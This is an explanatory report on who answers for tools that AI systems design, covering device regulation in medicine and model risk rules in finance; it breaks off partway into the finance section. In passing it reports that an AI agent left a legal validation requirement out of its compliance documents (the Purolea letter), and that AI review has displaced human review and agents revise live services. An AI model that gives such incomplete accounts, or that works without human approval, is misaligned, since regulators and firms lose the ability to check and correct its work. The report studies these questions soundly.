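# Human oversight and accountability in medicine, finance and logistics when AI designs the tools

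## What does it mean for AI to design a tool, and where can people exercise control?

Hospitals, banks and freight companies rely on automated tools for decisions that can injure people or cost them money, and some person or firm has to be accountable when a tool goes wrong. The rules that assign accountability developed when people designed these tools. An engineer chose a method, wrote the code and could later explain the choice to an inspector or a court. AI systems now do much of that work. They write, test and revise code, and at some companies they also review it. A firm can therefore sell or depend on a tool that none of its employees designed, and perhaps none of them has read its code.

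Three examples show the range of these tools. The dose calculator in an infusion pump computes how fast the pump should deliver a drug. A bank's credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. A warehouse scheduler assigns driverless vehicles their destinations and times.

"Tool" here means the finished product, and "designing system" means the AI system that produces or revises it. Both are software, but the tool may contain no AI. The dose calculator, for example, could be ordinary arithmetic that a designing system wrote and that runs unchanged on every pump for ten years. "Automated design" means a process in which AI makes most of the design choices and people, at most, set the aim and approve the result.

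### Answering for use and answering for design

Suppose a patient receives about twice the intended dose. If a nurse typed the patient's weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms, the error was in how the tool was used, and investigators would look at the nurse, the ward and the hospital's training. If the nurse typed the right number but the calculator converted it wrongly, nobody at the bedside could easily have prevented the error, and investigators would have to look at whoever specified, wrote, tested and released the software. Real cases mix the two. For example, a weight field with no unit printed beside it is a design fault that invites an error in use. But investigating design and use requires different evidence and usually leads to different people.

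Automation in a tool's use and automation in its design also vary independently. A scheduler that engineers wrote by hand may dispatch vehicles with nobody watching, while a credit model that an AI system built may only advise a loan officer who decides every case. A rule that requires a human in the loop for each loan therefore governs how the model is used, but doesn't address how much of its design is automated.

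*Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain a tool's design and conduct, and to face consequences for it. A pump maker is accountable if a regulator can order a recall and make the company explain the conversion error. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, so the pump maker is liable if it must pay the injured patient. One reason to distinguish the two is that a company can pay without explaining what happened. Cockburn (2026) argues in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that liability rules only work once a system has clear decision rights, auditable evidence and control points that keep working under stress. On this view, a firm has to build in accountability beforehand, partly by mapping who is responsible for what and checking the map against who can actually change what.

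*Human oversight* is people's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop a tool or the process that designs it. A warehouse supervisor has oversight of the scheduler if they can see vehicles bunching dangerously and halt them. Cockburn's test is whether the person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome", which is much stricter than whether a person was present.

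Engineers separate a tool's *requirement*, what it must achieve in the world, from its *specification*, the checkable statement they write to capture that requirement. The scheduler's requirement might be that vehicles never hit anyone, and its specification that no vehicle enters a zone where a floor sensor registers a person. *Verification* checks the tool against the specification. For example, engineers might simulate a million shifts and confirm that no vehicle enters an occupied zone. *Validation* checks that the tool meets the need in actual use. If the same engineers watch the real warehouse and discover that the sensors miss a worker standing on a pallet, the scheduler fails validation even though it passed verification. The distinction matters more when AI designs the tool, because a human engineer who has walked the warehouse floor may notice the pallet without being told to look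 for it, whereas an AI system may have only the written specification.

*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a tool is acceptable for its use. For example, a bank has assurance about a credit model if independent tests on past loans give it good reason to trust the model's estimates for current applicants. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A pump maker might claim that calculation errors will almost never cause an overdose, divide that claim into parts such as units, rounding and missing data, and support each part with test results. Cockburn insists that test results, a risk register and policies do not amount to such an argument until somebody explains why, together, they make the tool acceptable in a particular setting.

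### Four degrees of automated design

"AI-designed" covers arrangements that leave people with very different amounts to do. It helps to sort them into four degrees.

1. **AI suggests and a person writes.** A programmer working on the dose calculator accepts, rejects or rewrites a few proposed lines at a time.
2. **AI writes and a person reviews.** A coding agent, meaning an AI system that can carry out a whole programming task by itself, produces the new dosing function, and an engineer reads it before it joins the product.
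3. **AI writes and other AI reviews.** A separate AI system examines the dosing function. An engineer may approve the release without having read the code.
4. **AI revises a tool in service without a person approving each change.** The scheduler is running a live warehouse while a designing system rewrites its routing rules in response to congestion.

A degree describes how a particular change was made, so one company can work at several degrees on the same day. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of what happens after agents' code goes into production, describes the move from AI suggesting code to AI writing it as a shift from "human-authored, agent-assisted" to "agent-authored, human-reviewed" software, a description it takes from earlier work.

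OpenAI's Performance Factory, which the company described in November 2026, shows how small the gap before the last degree can be. The system deals with slowdowns in ChatGPT. When an alert fires, an agent opens a task, investigates, records what it finds and proposes a fix. An engineer reviews the fix, and once it is live, another agent checks whether performance has recovered. *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents had investigated 1,700 cases and found 600 root causes. Engineers still approved every change. Without that approval, much the same workflow would be revising a live service by itself.

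### Four points of control

People can control a tool when they set its requirements, review its design, approve its release, and supervise its use. The degree of automation affects what is left for a person to do at each of these points.

| | Setting the requirement | Reviewing the design | Approving release | Supervising use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI suggests, a person writes** | A person | A person, line by line while writing | A person who knows the design | A person |
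| **AI writes, a person reviews** | A person | A person, after the AI has finished | A person who has read the design | A person |
| **AI writes, other AI reviews** | A person | AI | A person who relies on test results and the AI's review | A person |
| **AI revises a tool in service** | A person, in advance | AI, or nobody | A person approves the process once, and no one approves each change | A person, whose tool may have changed since yesterday |

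Of the steps in designing a tool, setting the requirement is the one automation affects least. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and Santos, 2026) analyses a panel discussion among software and AI experts at Oregon State University in April 2026. People appear in that discussion as "the arbiters of intent", who say what the software is for and judge whether the result is fit for that purpose. Feng and colleagues use the discussion to distinguish access from control. AI gives many more people access to making software, but they expect control, the capacity to inspect, evaluate, integrate, maintain and govern the result, to concentrate among those who understand or own the code and the infrastructure. One panel is thin evidence for a forecast about a whole profession, but the distinction holds without it. A pharmacist who asks an agent for a dose calculator and gets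 one has access, but there may be no one in the hospital who can inspect, evaluate or maintain it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) fits the panel's picture. It reports that people in the company's laboratory still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Those decisions come at the two ends of the design process, the requirement and the release. Agents have taken over more of the work between them than at either end.

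Feng and colleagues recall the computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that programming is a kind of theory building, in which the programmer's real contribution is a mental model of why the system is as it is. An engineer who writes a dose calculator acquires that model while doing the work, and a careful reviewer acquires some of it. When AI writes the code and other AI reviews it, no person acquires the model this way, and the firm must get its explanation of the design from somewhere else. This matters even if the code is excellent, because accountability includes a duty to explain.

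People at a control point have an opportunity to catch faults, but they may still miss them. Some of the evidence on how often they catch faults is not encouraging.

### How far automation has gone

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", usually defined as the time a person takes to complete software tasks that the AI system solves half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November 2026, puts its doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, where a computer can check the answer. Building a small tool, such as a dose calculator,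 to a clear specification plausibly falls within that range.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 50% success rate used to define the horizons is a way of comparing models, not a standard anyone would accept for releasing a pump.

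METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and the results were weaker. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its own researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There were few such tasks, and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal points out, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at judgment. For now, the pattern supports leaving the requirement with people, but it is less reassuring about validation, which also takes judgment.

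Figures from daily work are lower and just as uneven. In November OpenAI published a sequel to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimating how often agents finish research assignments without human help. For assignments that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour assignments, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a model to users.

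The best evidence on what firms let AI systems do, as distinct from what the systems can do, comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. It draws on records of 196,212 pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that programmers submit for review before they are added to the main code. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

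In a little over two years, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. Volume grew 3.1 times over its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the company closed the gap mostly by automating review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. By the end, the company had begun to let some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval. This shift apparently happened without anyone setting out to remove people from the design.

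He and colleagues regard the firm as close to a best case for AI adoption, with unlimited tool budgets and strong encouragement from leadership, and they treat their estimates of the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. The same caution should apply to the review figures. Adoption elsewhere was patchier. A survey of more than 120,000 code repositories, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found coding agents in use in 22% to 29% of them in February 2026. But large firms are not far behind. Google said that AI generates 75% of its new code, according to an April 2026 Business Insider report cited in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026). The observations at the firm also stop in April, and at METR's rate the time horizon has doubled about twice since then.

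None of these figures comes from a pump maker, a bank or a warehouse operator, and closely regulated firms may well move more slowly. But the change may not stay inside software companies. Active users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found the fastest growth among people other than software developers, its original audience. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A credit analyst or a warehouse planner can now commission a tool without going through the engineering department, and so without its reviews.

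### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers and social scientists worried about accountability for automated systems well before AI wrote much code. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. The maker of a conventional machine is responsible for it because they know how it will behave. But if a machine keeps learning in operation, its maker cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do later. Matthias concluded that the maker cannot fairly be held responsible for such a machine, and that nobody is responsible, since the machine cannot be either.

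This argument applies only partly to automated design. If AI writes a dose calculator and the code then stays fixed, the manufacturer can test it for as long as it likes before release, and can decline to release a tool it does not understand. It seems fair to blame a manufacturer that skips this. The gap is more serious when AI revises a tool already in use, because the version running may no longer be the one the manufacturer tested. The law could still make the manufacturer pay for any harm, whether or not it was at fault, but that would not determine who can explain the design.

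Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused far more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them. Cockburn warns of the same problem when he writes that a person without time, training or authority becomes "the default liability holder".

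With the infusion pump, the nurse is the obvious person to hold responsible. When design is automated, the engineer who approved the change is another. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests had a human approval with no written comment, and the load on each reviewer had doubled. If one of those changes had caused harm, the log would have contained the name of a person who approved it, but might have contained little evidence of whether that person understood it.

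## Who answers for automated tools in medicine?

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device is accountable for its design, regardless of who or what designed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a manufacturer as any person or company that designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished device. Software can itself be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A pump maker that uses an AI system to write its dose calculator is therefore still the calculator's manufacturer, as it would be if it had hired a contractor.

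Individuals can be accountable too. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. The same statute covers medical devices and allows a conviction even if the executive did not know about the violation. Prosecutors seldom use it this way, but a firm that automates its design work still has executives with the authority to prevent or correct violations.

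### What a manufacturer has to do

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, replaced most of the agency's older text with an international standard, ISO 13485. The most relevant part here is *design controls*, the steps a firm must follow and document while it develops a device.

For the dose calculator, the pump maker would begin with a plan that assigns responsibility and authority. It would then write *design inputs*, which are checkable requirements such as "accepts weight in kilograms only". The code is a *design output*. Staff from the departments concerned would review the design at suitable stages. The pump maker would verify that the outputs meet the inputs, validate that the calculator works for nurses on a ward, transfer the design to production and control every later change. It would keep the records in a design file.

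Alongside this, the manufacturer manages risk, usually under another standard, ISO 14971. It lists the hazards, estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm, reduces the risks that are too high and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. Removing pounds from the screen would control the mix-up between pounds and kilograms better than a warning in the manual.

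The third set of duties comes from IEC 62304, a standard for the life cycle of device software that FDA recognises as a way to show good practice. It sorts software into three classes by the harm that a failure could contribute to: roughly, no injury, non-serious injury, and death or serious injury. A calculator that could cause a fatal overdose would normally belong in the highest class, which has the most demanding duties, including a detailed design for each unit of the software. When a manufacturer assigns the class, it must assume that the software will fail, because engineers have no accepted way to estimate how likely a particular bug is. It therefore cannot choose a lower class on the grounds that its programmer, human or AI, is careful.

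None of the three requires the manufacturer to state who or what wrote the code. ISO 13485 does require a firm to record who took part in each design review and to ensure that staff whose work affects quality are competent to do it. IEC 62304 requires test records to identify the tester but has no matching requirement for the programmer. It also has a category for software of unknown provenance, which covers off-the-shelf components and older code that lacks adequate development records. AI-written code does not obviously belong in that category, because the firm commissioned it for this device and can log how the agent produced it.

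The duties apply to the firm and the product, so a device still has an accountable manufacturer when its design is automated. The weakness is that design controls depend heavily on documents. A designing system could plausibly produce the plan, inputs, code, tests and the table that links them in a day or so. The file might then satisfy every clause without anyone at the firm having the understanding that people used to gain by writing it. An inspector could still ask the reviewers to explain the design, which is probably the best test available under the current rules.

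FDA has not finished its more specific guidance on AI. In January 2025 it issued a draft on what the makers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its whole life. The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed it as a second-tier priority the year before. The draft concerns devices that contain AI, so it would not apply to a calculator that AI wrote but that runs as ordinary arithmetic.

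### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer that wants to change a device already on sale must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the manufacturer normally needs a new application. If not, the manufacturer writes down its reasoning and goes ahead, and FDA may not see the decision unless an inspector asks for it.

A manufacturer can also include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application, describing future changes to the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the firm can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022, though *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, dates the first plans to 2020.

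Suppose a device uses AI to estimate a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its plan would have three parts. The *description of changes* lists what the manufacturer intends to change, such as retraining the model on records from more hospitals or accepting readings from a new brand of monitor. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change, including where the data will come from, how it will keep test records separate from training records, what score the new version must reach, and how it will release the update and tell users. In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

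Many changes fall outside such a plan. The device has to stay within its intended use, so the firm could not turn the sepsis estimator into a tool that orders antibiotics. The firm also cannot use the plan to make a change that fails the plan's acceptance tests, or a significant change that the plan doesn't list, however well it performs. FDA expects the listed changes to be specific enough for the firm to verify and validate, so a plan cannot give general permission to improve the product.

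That last limit matters most for automated design. FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled software allows software to update automatically, so a person need not approve every new version, but someone still has to foresee the kind of change. A designing system is useful partly because it may find a method its owners did not think of, and a plan that names retraining would not cover a completely different algorithm. Small changes need no application, but the manufacturer must judge whether each change is significant. If an agent rewrites parts of a calculator a hundred times a month, the manufacturer must make a hundred such judgments internally and may be tempted to automate them as well.

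### Advice that a clinician can check

Some medical software is exempt from all these duties because a professional decides whether to follow its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

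FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another legal briefing, identifies two concerns in the guidance: whether the software supports the professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can review the reasoning. The new guidance is less strict than the 2022 version about software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

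The exclusion rests on the assumptions that a clinician has the time, knowledge and on-screen information to evaluate the advice, and that reviewing a recommendation is a good substitute for controlling the software's design. A hospital pharmacist might, for example, ask an agent for a dose calculator. If the calculator shows colleagues the patient's weight, the formula and the guideline behind it, they can work out the dose themselves, and the calculator may well not count as a device. But the formula on the screen can be right while the code rounds badly for premature babies. Colleagues who check only the formula would miss the error. They would catch it if they repeated every calculation, but then they would have little reason to use the calculator.

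The legal test is whether the software enables clinicians to review its recommendations. The maker doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review them, or that they catch errors when they do. Once the software falls outside the definition of a medical device, design controls no longer apply. This leaves the clinician very close to being in Elish's moral crumple zone, although the hospital may also owe the patient a duty of care.

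### The Purolea letter

On 2 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to the owner of a small drug and cosmetics maker in Livonia, Michigan, over the firm's reliance on AI agents. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), followed an inspection in October 2025. The device rules described above did not apply because this was a drug case, but the firm had given AI agents work that every regulated manufacturer has to do.

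The firm told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make a product and check each batch. In device terms, AI had written much of the specification and the process for meeting it.

The inspectors also found that the firm had distributed its drugs without first carrying out *process validation*, which means showing with evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the intended quality. The firm replied that it had not known validation was legally required because the AI agent it used had never told it so. FDA did not accept this excuse and recorded the exchange as an example of "overreliance on artificial intelligence".

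FDA cited two rules from 1978, neither of which mentions AI. The first, 21 CFR 211.22(c), makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the product. FDA held that a firm may use AI to help create documents but must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules, and that Purolea violated this rule by not doing so. The second, 21 CFR 211.100, requires written production and process controls, and FDA cited it for the missing validation. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

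The plant had many problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at risk of a kind of contamination that has killed people elsewhere, and it relied on its suppliers' certificates without verifying that they were reliable. Nobody made sure that batch records were reviewed before release. The firm was also selling products for shingles and genital herpes that FDA regarded as unapproved new drugs. It had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter.

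The letter is better evidence of how FDA assigns accountability than of AI having caused the firm's trouble. The firm had many failings, a competent quality unit would have known about process validation, and a human consultant could have left it out too. FDA treats contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and it gave no more weight to an AI agent's omission than it would presumably give to a contractor's. However, a warning letter sets no binding precedent, and this firm appeared to have little capacity to argue.

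The demand for human clearance is harder to apply to software than to a few dozen production documents. Read literally, it would require a person to clear every change that a coding agent proposes, and many changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied would not meet that requirement. A device maker that worked the same way could say that its quality staff clear each release as a whole. The letter doesn't settle whether that would be enough, or what a reviewer must understand before clearing anything. It does establish that a firm can't excuse its ignorance of the rules by saying that it relied on an agent to know them.

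### The discussion paper on generative AI

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, contains the most detailed official thinking about generative AI in devices. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency proposes no policy change in it and leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas. The paper includes 26 questions for the public, and comments closed on 19 October.

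The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from only informing, to directing a person towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps firms bring such devices to market, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low in risk, while advising a patient how to adjust their insulin is high in risk, even though the software takes no action itself. An AI system that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection is lower in risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

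The user also affects the risk. A patient may be less able than a specialist to notice a bad answer, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that even a plain measurement can be risky if nobody can tell whether it is right. FDA does not consider software less directive because it tells the patient to talk to a doctor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked FDA to refine them. Covington notes that FDA has not described how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

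FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to approval before sale, modelled loosely on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. A manufacturer cannot test a chatbot on every possible question, just as an examiner cannot test a doctor on every possible patient. The first stage would be *benchmarking*, a set of standard tests conducted away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, which cover safety, clinical skill, performance across different conditions and groups of patients, and, for software that carries out several steps by itself, safe planning and use of other tools. One element includes weight-based dosing, unit conversions and implausible values, so testing it could catch the pump's conversion error.

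The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, would check the device in realistic use. The options run from tests on past patients' records to a prospective study, in which researchers follow new patients. A middle option is "shadow deployment", where the device runs in a live clinic but its outputs do not affect anyone's care. The manufacturer might also use actors trained to play patients, or have clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases. FDA doesn't think every device would need a prospective study. It asks whether the standard should be a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist.

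Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should write design inputs for generative AI. Lenz would settle those inputs before debating how to test, because the pass mark for a test should come from them. This seems right, and it applies equally to tools that AI designs. If the AI that designs a tool also proposes its requirements and pass marks, good test results show only that the tool meets them.

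FDA's most contentious question is whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. According to Wilson Sonsini, the paper describes three forms of monitoring. A manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the underlying model. Independent clinicians could grade samples of real inputs and outputs. Or the manufacturer could watch for declining performance as patients or data change. FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring, and who would check them.

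Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. It says that a study before launch tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells this kind of work and has lobbied for the change since 2024, but its argument still merits consideration. The obvious objection is that monitoring after sale finds a fault only once the device is in use, when patients may already have been harmed. Somebody must also recognise the fault, and the effects of a slightly wrong dose in a very sick patient may look like the illness. Lenz adds that older FDA guidance already allows a version of this trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

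Whether to accept less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward probably depends on the tool. A chatbot that accepts any question cannot be fully tested in advance, so some monitoring is unavoidable. A dose calculator takes only a few numbers, so its manufacturer can test it very thoroughly before release, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. It would be a mistake to relax that testing just because AI helped make the calculator.

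The paper also covers *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that device makers buy and build on. The developer of such a model can change it without the device maker's agreement, so a device might start to behave differently even though its manufacturer changed nothing. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect these changes and which of them should need its approval. It also raises the idea of a voluntary *master file*, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could cite in their applications. According to Innolitics, the file might include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates.

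Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that a master file would not authorise a model for any medical use, and that the device manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The manufacturer could therefore be accountable for a component that the regulator understands better than the manufacturer does. That may be tolerable if the manufacturer can test the finished device well, but it would be hard to reconcile with a duty to explain the design. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", so they may not volunteer much either.

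This framework concerns generative AI inside a device. FDA says it regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such, and would evaluate the finished product as people will use it. The framework would therefore apply to a chatbot built entirely by human engineers, but not to an ordinary dose calculator written entirely by an AI system.

Few products have tested these ideas so far. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995. Most went through the route for moderate-risk devices, which requires a firm to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Service found no generative device among them. Innolitics identifies one, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, and describes it as a conversational AI wrapped around a fixed protocol, with a clinician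 supervising. The two sources may define generative devices differently.

The FDA is unlikely to turn the new paper into rules quickly. It published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later, according to Covington. The new paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

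### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also makes the manufacturer responsible and does not address who or what wrote the code. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, with attention to the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a *notified body* must assess the manufacturer before the product can carry the CE mark that allows its sale.

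The EU's medical device regulation differs from US law in two ways that matter for automated tools. First, each manufacturer must have at least one qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose duties include ensuring that devices are properly checked before release and that the technical documentation stays up to date. This person is identifiable but need not understand the code. Second, the regulation does not exclude software whose advice a clinician can review, as US law does. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least a medium-risk device, and its class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. The pharmacist's calculator could therefore count as a device in the EU but not in the US, though the EU partly exempts hospitals that make devices for their own use. Makers of AI devices must also comply with the EU's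 AI Act, and in May Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) described this double burden as still "a reality".

European rules also matter in Britain because about 90% of the medical devices used there carry the CE mark, according to Sidley's *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* explains that the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published draft regulations in May 2026 that would bring domestic law closer to the EU's. They would also introduce predetermined change control plans for software. An *approved body*, the British counterpart of a notified body, would have to approve the plan before the manufacturer made any change under it. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* expected the regulations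 to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, if Parliament agrees.

Broader changes may follow. A national commission that the MHRA set up in 2025 published its advice in September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Under one recommendation, new AI models would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and would be given fuller authorisation if they performed well. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator. This approach is close to the trade that FDA only asks about, except that the early users would be healthcare providers able to show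 they were ready.

The commission reasoned that existing rules suit products that change little, which a regulator can judge reliably in one assessment, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, had told a parliamentary inquiry in June that regulation is based on a very long development time, while AI has a much faster cycle. Automated design is likely to widen that gap, because a manufacturer could have a new version ready before the regulator has finished assessing the last one.

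The commission also found that many makers of AI software place their own products in the lowest risk class, which limits regulators' understanding of the risks. It recommended a "shared-responsibility model" that would give manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties and use sales contracts to set out who controls which risks. The model is meant to keep frontline staff from bearing the whole burden once a product is in use. HTN describes the contracts as covering deployment and use, so a hospital that wanted the manufacturer to explain an AI-written design would have to negotiate for that separately.

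## Who answers for automated tools in finance?

A US bank can normally start using a new credit model without asking a regulator first. Examiners later review how the bank governs its models, and the bank is accountable for all of them, including those it bought. The practices examiners look for are called *model risk management*. Model risk is the potential for harm, mostly financial, when people base decisions on a model's output. Even an accurate model carries this risk if people use it for the wrong purpose.

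The main US text is joint guidance issued on 17 April 2026 by three federal bank supervisors: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that large banks had built their model departments around.

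### What counts as a model

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. A credit model clearly fits this definition. Simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, does not, and neither does software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The 2011 definition was broader because it also included mathematical theories and did not require the method to be complex.

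A bank's loan repayment calculator would therefore probably fall outside the guidance, even if a rounding error overcharged every borrower. By contrast, a dose calculator that uses equally ordinary arithmetic can belong to the strictest class of medical device software.

Under the guidance, banks should concentrate on material models. A model's materiality depends on its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

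The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk, which can come from having many models or complex ones. Small banks have had few models of their own partly because modellers are expensive, and coding agents could change this quickly. The guidance might apply to a bank with $5 billion in assets that uses an agent to build 20 models, even if the bank hires no modellers.

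### Validation and effective challenge

Banks normally *validate* a model before using it. In finance, validation also includes much of what engineers call verification. The guidance divides validation into three parts.

To check a model's *conceptual soundness*, a validator assesses the developer's main design choices and assumptions, the data behind the model and the tests the developer ran. For a credit model, the validator might ask why it uses the number of months since an applicant last moved house, or whether the loans in its data include any from a recession. The agencies accept that theory will not justify every model. For some, they suggest measuring how much each input affects the result, or comparing the model with another.

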